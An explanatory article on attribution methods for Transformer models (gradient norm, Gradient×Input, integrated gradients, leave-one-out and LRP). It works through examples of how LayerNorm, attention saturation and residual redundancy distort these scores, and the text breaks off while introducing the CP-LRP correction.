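# Testing Gradient and Attention Explanations of Transformer Models Against Known Answers

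## What do gradient and attention explanations of a Transformer claim?

Gradient and attention explanations estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. For text, they give each token (a word or piece of a word) a score called an attribution. Gradient methods derive the score from how fast the output changes as the numbers representing the token change. Attention methods derive it from weights that the model computes when it passes information between tokens. Some variants score internal parts of the model instead. Developers use the scores mostly for debugging, such as checking whether a classifier with good test results depends on words that should not matter.

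Different methods can give very different answers. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) apply four of them to one sentence from SST2, a set of short movie-review excerpts labeled positive or negative. The classifier is BERT, an early Transformer from Google. The gradient norm gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. Gradient×Input gives it the lowest, as does LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many copies of the sentence with random words masked. Integrated gradients puts it in the middle. In a blog post with the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) show the example again, but with LIME also putting the token in the middle. They note that the choice of masking token can noticeably change LIME's scores for a single input. A developer who suspected that the classifier associates certain names with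 praise could find support for this in one set of scores and evidence against it in another.

Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The methods can disagree even when the code has no bugs, because they measure different things.

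### From a sentence to a prediction

A Transformer given the sentence "the plot is not dull" first splits it into tokens. Each word here can be one token, while rarer words are split into pieces such as "cious" or "ing". Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the next steps in pseudocode. The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a learned table. BERT and GPT-2 then add a second vector for the token's position, because without it the model would treat the sentence as an unordered bag of words. In GPT-2 small, the model studied in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), each of these vectors has 768 entries.

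The sum of the two vectors is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector kept for each token. Every later part of the model adds its output to this vector. Each Transformer layer has two such parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block.

Attention carries information from one token to another. The block multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "dull", it takes the dot product of the query at "dull" with the key at each token (it multiplies the entries pairwise and adds them up) and divides by the square root of the key's length, d. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

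aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The block sums the value vectors using these weights, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds it to the residual stream at "dull". If the weight on "not" is large, the vector at "dull" then holds information about the negation, and later layers can represent the phrase as mild praise. Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, do this in parallel; GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. In BERT every token can attend to the whole sentence, but in GPT-2 a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

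The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function g, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(h) = W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A simple choice for g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. BERT and GPT-2 use a similar but smoother function.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, keeps the size of the vectors under control. It subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and offset β to each entry:

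LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ)/σ + β

Before the scale and offset, the vector (1, 2, 3) becomes roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Models differ in where they put this step. BERT normalises after each block, so the residual stream itself passes through LayerNorm:

h ← LayerNorm(h + Block(h))

GPT-2 normalises before each block. Only the copy that the block reads passes through LayerNorm, and the stream carries on unaltered until a final LayerNorm after the last layer:

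h ← h + Block(LayerNorm(h))

Modern models consistently use the second arrangement, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) reports that Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this arrangement makes the training of deep Transformers much more stable. The Llama models follow GPT-2's order but use a simpler normalisation, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives the equations for a group of such models that includes Llama 3.1 70B.

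A language model's final step is to multiply the last vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In place of the unembedding matrix, a sentiment classifier has a small output layer that produces logits for its labels.

Because the blocks only ever add to the stream, its final state in a model like GPT-2 is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, with the LayerNorm steps left out for simplicity, as

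h_final = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + FFNₖ)

where h₀ is the embedding and k runs over the layers. This sum is what makes it reasonable to ask how much a single attention head or feed-forward block contributed to a logit, as well as how much a word did. It supports exact accounting only if one treats the scaling inside LayerNorm as fixed for the input in question.

### What each score measures

The simplest explanation takes the attention weight aᵢⱼ as the importance of token j. The model already computes these weights, and they look like shares because they are positive and sum to one. But each weight only scales a value vector inside one head of one layer. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weight alone does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies.

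Gradient methods directly measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Words are discrete, with nothing halfway between "dull" and "plot", so these methods use the embedding xᵢ, whose entries can vary continuously. Let f be the logit or probability being explained. Its gradient with respect to xᵢ, written ∇ᵢf, is a list of slopes, one for each entry of the embedding.

The gradient norm is the length of that list taken as a vector:

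Gradient norm of token i = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖

A high gradient norm means that a small change in a token's embedding could change the output a lot. The norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether the token counts for or against the prediction.

Gradient×Input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

Gradient×Input of token i = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Gradient×Input has a sign, and it depends on the gradient's direction as well as its size. Suppose an embedding has two entries and the gradient is (3, −4). The gradient norm is 5 whatever the embedding is, but Gradient×Input is −5 if the embedding is (1, 2) and 0 if it is (4, 3). This is one way a token can rank highest by gradient norm and lowest by Gradient×Input, as "eastwood" did.

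Integrated gradients, or IG, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to represent the absence of information. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG of token i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps; Bastings and colleagues used 100 and 1,000. The usual baseline for images is a black picture. For text, several baselines are possible, including a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and the embedding of a mask or unknown-word token.

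Leave-one-out, or LOO, needs no gradient. It removes or masks one token, runs the model again and records the difference:

LOO of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

### Four answers for one function

A function with two inputs is enough to separate the methods. Let

f = 3a + ab

with a = 1 and b = 2, so that f = 3 + 2 = 5. The baseline is a = 0, b = 0, where f is also 0, and removing an input means setting it to zero.

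The slope of f is 3 + b = 5 in a and a = 1 in b. These are also the gradient norms, since each input has a single entry. Multiplying them by the inputs gives Gradient×Input scores of 5 and 2. For IG, the straight path runs through the points (α, 2α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Along this path, the slope in a is 3 + 2α, which averages 4, and the slope in b is α, which averages ½. Multiplying these averages by the distances 1 and 2 gives IG scores of 4 and 1. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 5 to 0, and setting b to zero lowers it from 5 to 3, so the leave-one-out scores are 5 and 2.

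| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient×Input | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 2 | 7 |

All of these figures are correct. They differ because of the term ab, which equals 2 here and becomes zero if either input is zero. Leave-one-out attributes the full 2 to each input because it measures how much the output would drop without that input. IG splits the 2 evenly because it divides the total of 5 between the two inputs.

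Gradient×Input matches leave-one-out in this case only because f is a straight line in each input when the other is held fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function for which the two methods differ: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and Gradient×Input are both zero, even though x is the only input and the output has changed from its baseline value. Leave-one-out and IG both give 1. This flattening is called saturation, and it was a main reason for inventing IG. A Transformer's attention, LayerNorm and residual connections can distort its gradients in other ways.

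The ranking of the inputs can change too. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the person has invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. The paper calls scores like the slopes local, because they describe the effect of small changes around the present input. It calls scores like the dollar contributions global, because they describe the effect of having the input at all compared with a baseline. The gradient norm is local, while the other three methods in the table are global. People seem to want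 a global score for most explanations, but a local score is the right one for finding the smallest edit that would change a prediction.

IG is the only one of the four whose scores sum to 5 in the worked example. This property, called conservation or completeness, means that the attributions add up to the output being explained or, if the baseline has its own output, to the difference between the two outputs.

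Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here Rᵢ is the attribution of input i. IG satisfies conservation by the fundamental theorem of calculus, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. Conservation rules out double counting, but it only weakly tests whether the total is divided correctly among the inputs, since two inputs whose scores must sum to 5 would pass with either 5 and 0 or 0 and 5.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where f is 4, the difference to explain shrinks to 1. Since a has the same value in the baseline and the input, IG now assigns 0 to a and 1 to b. Conservation still holds, but the ranking of a and b has reversed.

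No formula that gives each input a single number can remove the conflict. In the worked example, removing a lowers the output by 5, removing b lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5. Scores of 5 and 2 would match the individual removals but add up to 7, so no pair of scores can match all three drops. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version for a group of methods that includes Gradient×Input, IG and leave-one-out with removed inputs set to zero. The scores match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all agree. A Transformer that classifies "not dull" as praise does not behave linearly, so these scores cannot match every removal.

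### Faithful, plausible, and hard to check

Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. This fits the two-input function, where the formula is known and the only open question is how to divide its output between the inputs. It applies less well to "eastwood", where the developer wants to know whether the classifier in fact relies on the name, and some sets of scores will answer that better than others. Bastings and colleagues similarly note that methods with different definitions should be expected to give different results, yet most are claimed to identify the features most relevant to the model's prediction.

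What the developer needs is usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, BERT classifiers trained on longer movie reviews learn to largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". A method that highlighted the adjectives in such a review would convince most readers but give them a false idea of how the classifier works. Highlighting the digits would be faithful, even though it would look odd. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

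This makes visual inspection a poor test. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose explanations match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely. A strange-looking explanation is also ambiguous, because if "eastwood" ranks highest, the classifier may have learned to link the name with good reviews, or the method may have gone wrong. To tell which, we would already need to know what the classifier relies on, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

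Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017. They reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished among side effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned instead to mathematical axioms such as conservation. Axioms can rule out some bad methods, but as the moved baseline shows, they leave much undecided.

Others have used a substitute for the missing answer. Bastings and colleagues list several, including human judgements, gradients, the model's internal representations and changes in its predicted probabilities, and note that the resulting recommendations diverged. Leave-one-out is another possible substitute, but it is itself one of the methods in dispute. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, labels the removal of tokens "ground truth" but also cautions that it may create unnatural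 inputs. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

The remaining option is to set up tests whose answers are known beforehand. Researchers have planted tokens that determine the label in training data, chosen sentences in which grammar dictates which word should determine the model's prediction, and built models to their own design. Bastings and colleagues point out that the more artificial set-ups guarantee that the model uses certain features, but the findings may not hold for real datasets.

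## How do attention, LayerNorm and residual connections distort gradients?

A test with a known answer can show that a method fails on a Transformer, but explaining the failure requires examining the architecture. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) analyzed the layers mathematically and traced most of the problems with Gradient×Input to LayerNorm and the attention heads. Residual connections cause a different problem because they let several parts of a model supply the same information.

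In all these cases the software computes the slopes correctly. The error comes from reading a slope as a contribution.

### Stretching the input

Ali and colleagues check conservation one layer at a time. Suppose a layer turns inputs xᵢ into outputs yⱼ, and f is the model output to explain. Gradient×Input gives scores at both points, and the layer conserves the total if

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼ ∂f/∂yⱼ

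If every layer does this, the token scores sum to f. A layer that does not will make the total wrong for everything before it.

We can test whether a layer preserves the total of the Gradient×Input scores by scaling its inputs. If we multiply all the inputs by a number c, then by the chain rule, the rate at which f changes at c = 1 is Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the total of the scores. The layer therefore preserves the total if scaling up its inputs by 1% also scales up its outputs by 1%. Matrix multiplication and ReLU both meet this condition. Bias terms do not scale with the input, so part of the total goes to them.

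Attention multiplies weights by values, and LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation. Both operations can stop gradient-based scores from adding up to the output. If two quantities each grow by 1%, their product grows by about 2% and their ratio does not change. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the general result for scores that also count the bias terms. When the scores for two quantities each add up correctly, multiplying the quantities doubles the total score, and dividing one by the other makes it zero. The same doubling occurred in the earlier function 3a + ab, where ab was counted twice.

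### LayerNorm

The learned scale and offset at the end of LayerNorm act like an ordinary linear layer, so the analysis can leave them out. Programs add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(Var + ε)

Stretching the input by c multiplies each deviation from the mean by c and the variance by c²:

yᵢ(c) = c(xᵢ − μ) / √(c²Var + ε)

Without ε, c would cancel and the output would not move at all. With ε, the derivative at c = 1 is

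dyᵢ/dc = yᵢ − yᵢ · Var/(ε + Var) = yᵢ · ε/(ε + Var)

The same factor applies to every entry of the output. Writing R for a Gradient×Input score, the totals before and after the layer are therefore related by

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε/(ε + Var) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

This is Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues, who write the factor as 1 − Var/(ε + Var). If ε is 10⁻⁵ and the variance is 4.67, about two millionths of the total remains.

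Take x = (1, 2, 6) as an example. The mean is 3, the variance is 14/3 ≈ 4.67, and the normalised vector is (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). Let the output f be the third normalised value, 1.389, and ignore ε. The slopes are

∂f/∂xⱼ = (1/σ)(δ₃ⱼ − 1/3 − y₃yⱼ/3)

where δ₃ⱼ is 1 for the third entry and 0 for the others. The last column below gives the drop in f when one entry becomes zero.

| Entry | Slope | Gradient×Input | Drop in f if set to zero |
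|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| 2 | −0.055 | −0.110 | −0.008 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 2.613 |

The Gradient×Input scores sum to zero, although f is 1.389. They also rank the inputs poorly. The 2 has the largest score in absolute value, yet setting it to zero barely changes f, while setting the 6 to zero makes f negative. The gradient for the 6 is small because raising it increases both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation that divides this distance, and the two effects almost cancel.

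Scaling the input to LayerNorm changes the gradient norm without changing LayerNorm's output. The vectors (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) have the same normalised values, so the rest of the model receives the same input from both. But the gradient at (10, 20, 60) is ten times smaller, and its norm falls from 0.071 to 0.007. Gradient×Input does not change, because the larger inputs offset the smaller gradient.

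#### One token at a time

Ali and colleagues write the mean and variance as averages over the N tokens of a sequence. Standard LayerNorm instead averages over the d entries of a single token's vector, as in the formulas that *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) sets out. The derivation above still holds, because it only requires that the numbers being stretched are the same ones that determine the mean and variance. For the vector xₜ of one token t, with normalised version yₜ, it gives

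xₜ · ∂f/∂xₜ = ε/(ε + Varₜ) · (yₜ · ∂f/∂yₜ)

Each token's own Gradient×Input score is close to zero at the point where its vector enters LayerNorm. This is stricter than requiring only that the scores sum to zero over tokens, which would still allow individual tokens to have large positive and negative scores. If (1, 2, 6) were a token's whole vector, its score would be zero.

RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models, has the same problem. The derivative in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) is

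∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (√C/‖x‖)(δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/C)

where C is the number of entries. Multiplying by xⱼ and summing over j gives exactly zero. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, use a shorter argument for models that normalise each query and key inside attention. The loss L is the same for a query q and for any positive multiple cq. Differentiating L(cq) = L(q) at c = 1 gives q · ∇L = 0, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the query.

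The consequences depend on where a model applies LayerNorm. In BERT, the residual stream passes through LayerNorm after every block, so every token's score is close to zero there. Scores earlier in the network can be nonzero because attention and bias terms do not scale in proportion to their inputs. But the sum of those scores comes from this lack of proportionality and has no fixed relation to the output.

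In GPT-2, the residual stream itself passes only through the final LayerNorm. If we score the embedding and each block's output by its dot product with the gradient at the input to that LayerNorm, the scores must add up to almost zero, however large the logit is. The exact accounting described earlier therefore requires treating the scaling inside LayerNorm as fixed.

Normalisation distorts gradients less for small components of the residual stream than for the whole vector. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares normalisation to projecting a point in the plane onto a circle. Moving the point outward doesn't change its projection, while moving it sideways has its full effect. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the output of one attention head is usually almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so adding it is mostly a sideways move. Nanda used gradients to estimate the effect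 of replacing activations from one prompt with those from another in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for individual heads but bad for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward block. A token's embedding is among the components most affected, because it makes up most or all of that token's stream at the start of the model.

### Attention

A head's output at token i is yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Token j affects this output through its value and key, and token i also affects it through its query. If every token's vector grows by 1%, the values grow by 1%, but the attention scores that enter the softmax, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, grow by about 2% because both the query and the key grow. The head's output therefore does not usually grow by 1%.

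Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues gives the size of the discrepancy. Let x be the vectors that supply keys and values, and x′ those that supply queries. In self-attention these are the same tokens in two roles. The proposition leaves out the value matrix, which one can treat as a separate linear layer, and it assumes no bias terms in the queries and keys:

Σⱼ R(xⱼ) + Σᵢ R(x′ᵢ) = Σᵢ R(yᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ Covᵢ(sᵢ, x) · ∂f/∂yᵢ

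Covᵢ is the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors, with each token j weighted by aᵢⱼ. Conservation fails whenever the last term is not zero. This is likely to be common, because the attention scores are computed from the token vectors.

To simplify the equation, Ali and colleagues assume that the attention scores and the token vectors both have a weighted average of zero. Taken literally, this would make the head's output zero, because that output is the weighted average of the token vectors. But the result does not depend on the assumption. The general equation in the paper's appendix has two correction terms, E[(s − E[s])x] and E[s(x − E[x])]. Each equals the ordinary covariance, so the correction is still twice the covariance.

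Gradient×Input scores for attention can sum to more or less than the output. Suppose a token with query 1 attends to two tokens with keys 2 and 0 and values 1 and 0, without the division by √d. The attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881. The first value scores 0.881, and the first key and the query score 0.210 each. The total is 1.301, which is 48% too high. Swapping the two values changes the output to 0.119. The second value then scores 0.119, but the first key and the query score −0.210 each, because more attention to the first token would lower the output. The total is −0.301, even though the output is positive.

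#### Saturation

The covariance term describes an error in the total. Individual scores can also become far too small when the softmax is nearly certain. For a single reading token, the slope of the output with respect to the attention score of token j is

∂y/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − y)

Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 5 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.993, so the output is 0.993. The gradient of the output with respect to that token's score is 0.993 × (1 − 0.993), or about 0.0066. Yet masking the token leaves all the weight on the other one, and the output falls to 0.

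Even a milder change, lowering the first attention score from 5 to 0, reduces the weight from 0.993 to 0.5. The average slope over that change is about 0.099, roughly 15 times the slope at the starting point. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between a tangent and a secant, the straight line between two points on a curve. It notes that derivatives at the original input generally cannot reconstruct the change that masking causes. Masking a token also changes the weights and values at the same time, which adds a term that neither slope includes.

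In this example, Gradient×Input still gives the first token a large score through its value, but it gives too little credit to whatever made the head attend to that token. Liang and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, with a question about "the author of the play". That phrase determines which name is the answer. If a saturated head selects the name, the gradient can credit "Shakespeare" while giving almost no credit to the phrase.

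Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this pattern in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. They replaced individual queries and keys with their values from a second prompt, ranked them by the effect on the output, and compared this ranking with one from a gradient-based estimate. Many queries and keys with large effects ranked low on the estimate, and many of these had caused large changes in the attention weights. When they recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model, the estimate missed far fewer important queries and keys. Since they changed only that step, this is good evidence that the softmax caused the errors.

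The slope aⱼ(vⱼ − y) also vanishes when all the tokens have the same value, because the weighted average y then equals that value too. *Mean Mode Screaming* (Lu, 2026), a study of why very deep image generators sometimes collapse during training, proves this for value vectors in general. In one 400-layer model, the token vectors became nearly identical, and the gradients for the query and key matrices fell by roughly four orders of magnitude.

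If two tokens both have a value of 1, masking the first shifts all the weight to the second and the output stays at 1, so a zero slope is also the right answer for masking a single token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls such compensation "attention self-repair" and argues that it leads gradient methods to underestimate important components. The first token can supply the head's whole output and still receive no credit for drawing attention, because the second would supply the same value if the first were masked.

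### Residual connections

Adding a block's output to the residual stream does not break conservation. Increasing two terms by 1% increases their sum by 1%, and Mehri and colleagues prove that the sum of two functions that conserve the total also conserves it. Residual connections cause difficulty because they create many parallel paths from a token to the output.

Each block k changes the stream from h to h + Block(h). If Jₖ is the matrix of slopes of the block's output with respect to its input, the slopes of the stream after two blocks are

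(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

The four terms correspond to four routes: around both blocks, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Each additional block doubles the number of routes, so GPT-2 small, with 24 blocks, has about 17 million even before counting separate heads and tokens. The gradient sums the terms from all of these routes.

Copies can stand in for one another in such a structure. In the sentence "the plot is not dull", two heads might both write into the stream at "dull" that a negation is present. A later block then sees a strong signal but does not need all of it, since one copy is enough to recognise the phrase as mild praise. Let a and b be the strengths of the two copies, and let

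f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The function f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) is a smooth version of "a or b". It is 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. Its slopes are 1 − b for a and 1 − a for b. At a = b = 1 both slopes are zero, so the gradient norm and Gradient×Input give each input a score of zero. Removing a alone leaves f = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, and removing b alone does the same, so the leave-one-out scores are zero too. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

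This happens even when the copies are imperfect. At a = b = 0.9, f is 0.99, but Gradient×Input and leave-one-out give each copy a score of only 0.09. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does better. At a = b = 1, it gives each copy a score of ½, because its path starts where neither copy is present and the slopes are still large.

Adding second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change, does not necessarily help. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes them to catch effects that a zero slope hides. In the example above, the second derivative that mixes a and b is −1, which exactly predicts the loss of 1 when both copies disappear. But HETA's curvature score uses only second derivatives within a single token's embedding. If a and b came from different tokens, those derivatives would be zero, and so would the result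 of the method's other test, which masks one token at a time.

This kind of redundancy also occurs outside toy functions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that trained models often compensate when an attention head is removed. Residual connections make redundancy easy because they give every block access to the outputs of all earlier blocks, but two tokens could supply the same evidence in a network without them.

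Parallel paths can also have opposing effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, it gives −0.9975, and the estimated net effect is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár and colleagues describe this as a second reason why gradients overlook important components. They examined three of the worst misses that a correction for such cancellation had fixed. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with other paths cancelling it. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain it.

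### How badly conservation fails in trained models

Ali and colleagues tested conservation on a Transformer that classifies movie-review excerpts from SST2 and on a two-layer Graphormer, a Transformer for graphs. The Graphormer recognises handwritten MNIST digits from graphs that link neighbouring patches of each image. For each example, the researchers compared the model's output score with the sum of the Gradient×Input scores over all input embeddings.

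On SST2, the Gradient×Input sums tracked the output much less closely than those of a corrected method, which treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator as constants. On MNIST, the Gradient×Input sums were "almost anticorrelated" with the output, so a higher output tended to come with a lower sum. The corrected method still showed small deviations, which the paper attributes to bias terms. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) gives the same explanation for the remaining gap in models that compare sentences.

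Scores can rank patches well even when they add up to the wrong total. Ali and colleagues also started from an empty graph, added the MNIST patches in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct digit. Gradient×Input reached 0.942 on this test, even though its scores summed to nearly the opposite of the output. A random order reached 0.324 and the corrected method 0.948. If a layer shrinks every patch's score by a similar factor, it makes the total wrong without harming the order. The gap between Gradient×Input and the corrected method was larger on SST2, where they reached 0.847 and 0.908.

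Mehri and colleagues measured conservation in seven image classifiers built on Transformers, using 100 photographs. The Gradient×Input totals differed from the output by 8.3 on average, with model averages between 1.3 and 13.6. To find which part of the architecture distorts gradients most, they started from a fully corrected method on one model, restored the ordinary gradient for one type of layer at a time, and deleted image regions in order of their scores. The corrected method scored 71.7 on a measure where higher is better. Restoring the ordinary gradient for attention lowered this to 65.2, and doing so for LayerNorm lowered it to 49.9. The smooth activation functions in the feed-forward blocks also break conservation in theory, but restoring their ordinary gradient made almost no difference.

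These results suggest that LayerNorm is the larger problem. However, restoring the ordinary gradient for both attention and LayerNorm gave a score of 61.2, better than restoring it for LayerNorm alone, so the two errors seem to partly offset each other. Restoring it for either one alone worsened the match between highlighted regions and object outlines by about the same amount.

Integrated gradients also missed the output in these classifiers, by 6.2 on average, although it satisfies conservation in theory. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability and prove that no fixed number of steps can avoid it. A single LayerNorm can produce such an error. On a path from the zero vector to (1, 2, 6), with ε = 10⁻⁵, the third normalised value reaches 1.374 of its final 1.389 after only 1% of the path, because LayerNorm enlarges even a very short vector to the standard size. Nearly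 all of the change then happens within the first of 50 equal steps. The scores should sum to 1.389, but they sum to about 0.009 if the program uses the slope at the end of each step and about 19 if it uses the slope at the beginning.

### Right answers to a different question

The vanishing score at LayerNorm is correct for small changes, because stretching a vector just before the model normalises it has no effect on the result. Training depends on the gradient reflecting this. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model with 17.65 million parameters in two ways, one using the ordinary gradient and the other treating the number that divides each query as a constant. The second method changes only the gradients, not the model's outputs, but it led to a test loss 0.060 nats per token higher (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

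The altered gradient lengthened queries, which would sharpen the model's attention if the normalisation did not then remove the extra length. Because all tokens share the matrix that produces their queries, these useless changes also turned other tokens' queries in the wrong direction. The researchers could not detect a gap when the model also had a learnable scale, so the harm is not universal. But *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) had already concluded that the derivatives through the mean and variance matter more to LayerNorm's success than normalising the forward pass.

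The ordinary gradient can therefore be better for training a model but worse for explaining it. Training takes many small steps, so it needs a local score, but most explanations need a global one.

Which failures count as distortion depends on what a score is meant to measure. The failure of conservation is a problem for Gradient×Input scores presented as shares of the output, but not for gradient norms, which nobody expects to add up to the output. Saturation is a problem for both when someone takes a low score to mean that the model did not use a token. If "eastwood" had a gradient norm near zero, the classifier might not be using the name, or the name's effect might already be so strong that small changes to its embedding barely change the output.

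Redundancy is harder to classify. When either of two copies is enough, slightly changing one copy or removing it completely has no effect, so a score of zero is correct in both cases. Only removing both copies shows that the model relies on them, so a more accurate gradient would not reveal this reliance.

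## Can better backward rules repair the gradient?

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, a fixed rule divides the score among the layer's inputs. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. Researchers choose the rules, so they can replace those that fail in a Transformer and keep the ordinary gradient everywhere else.

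### The rule for a linear layer

Suppose a layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and each zⱼ has already received a score R(zⱼ). The basic LRP rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it added to the sum:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · R(zⱼ)

If inputs of 2 and 1 have weights of 3 and −1, they contribute 6 and −1 to an output of 5. The rule splits an output score of 10 in the same proportions, giving the inputs scores of 12 and −2. The second input's score is negative because it lowered the output. Programs add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so papers call this the ε-rule. The bias bⱼ also gets a share of the score, which goes no further back.

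For a linear layer, this LRP rule is equivalent to Gradient×Input. If R(zⱼ) is zⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ, then zⱼ cancels and the rule gives xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ, which equals xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ by the chain rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) proves this and the matching results for a Transformer's other layers. LRP therefore needs new rules only where the network is not linear.

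The activation function g in a feed-forward block is easy to handle because it turns one number into one number, so its input receives the whole score. Attention and LayerNorm are harder because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input.

### Holding two quantities constant

Ali and colleagues compared Gradient×Input with a corrected method that treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants. An attention head then computes a fixed weighted average, and LayerNorm subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both operations are linear, so the ε-rule applies. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

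The change takes very little code. Software that computes gradients records every operation in the model, and the PyTorch library has a function, detach, that removes a value from this record. The value still enters the calculation, but the gradient treats it as fixed. With square brackets around the detached terms, the two layers become

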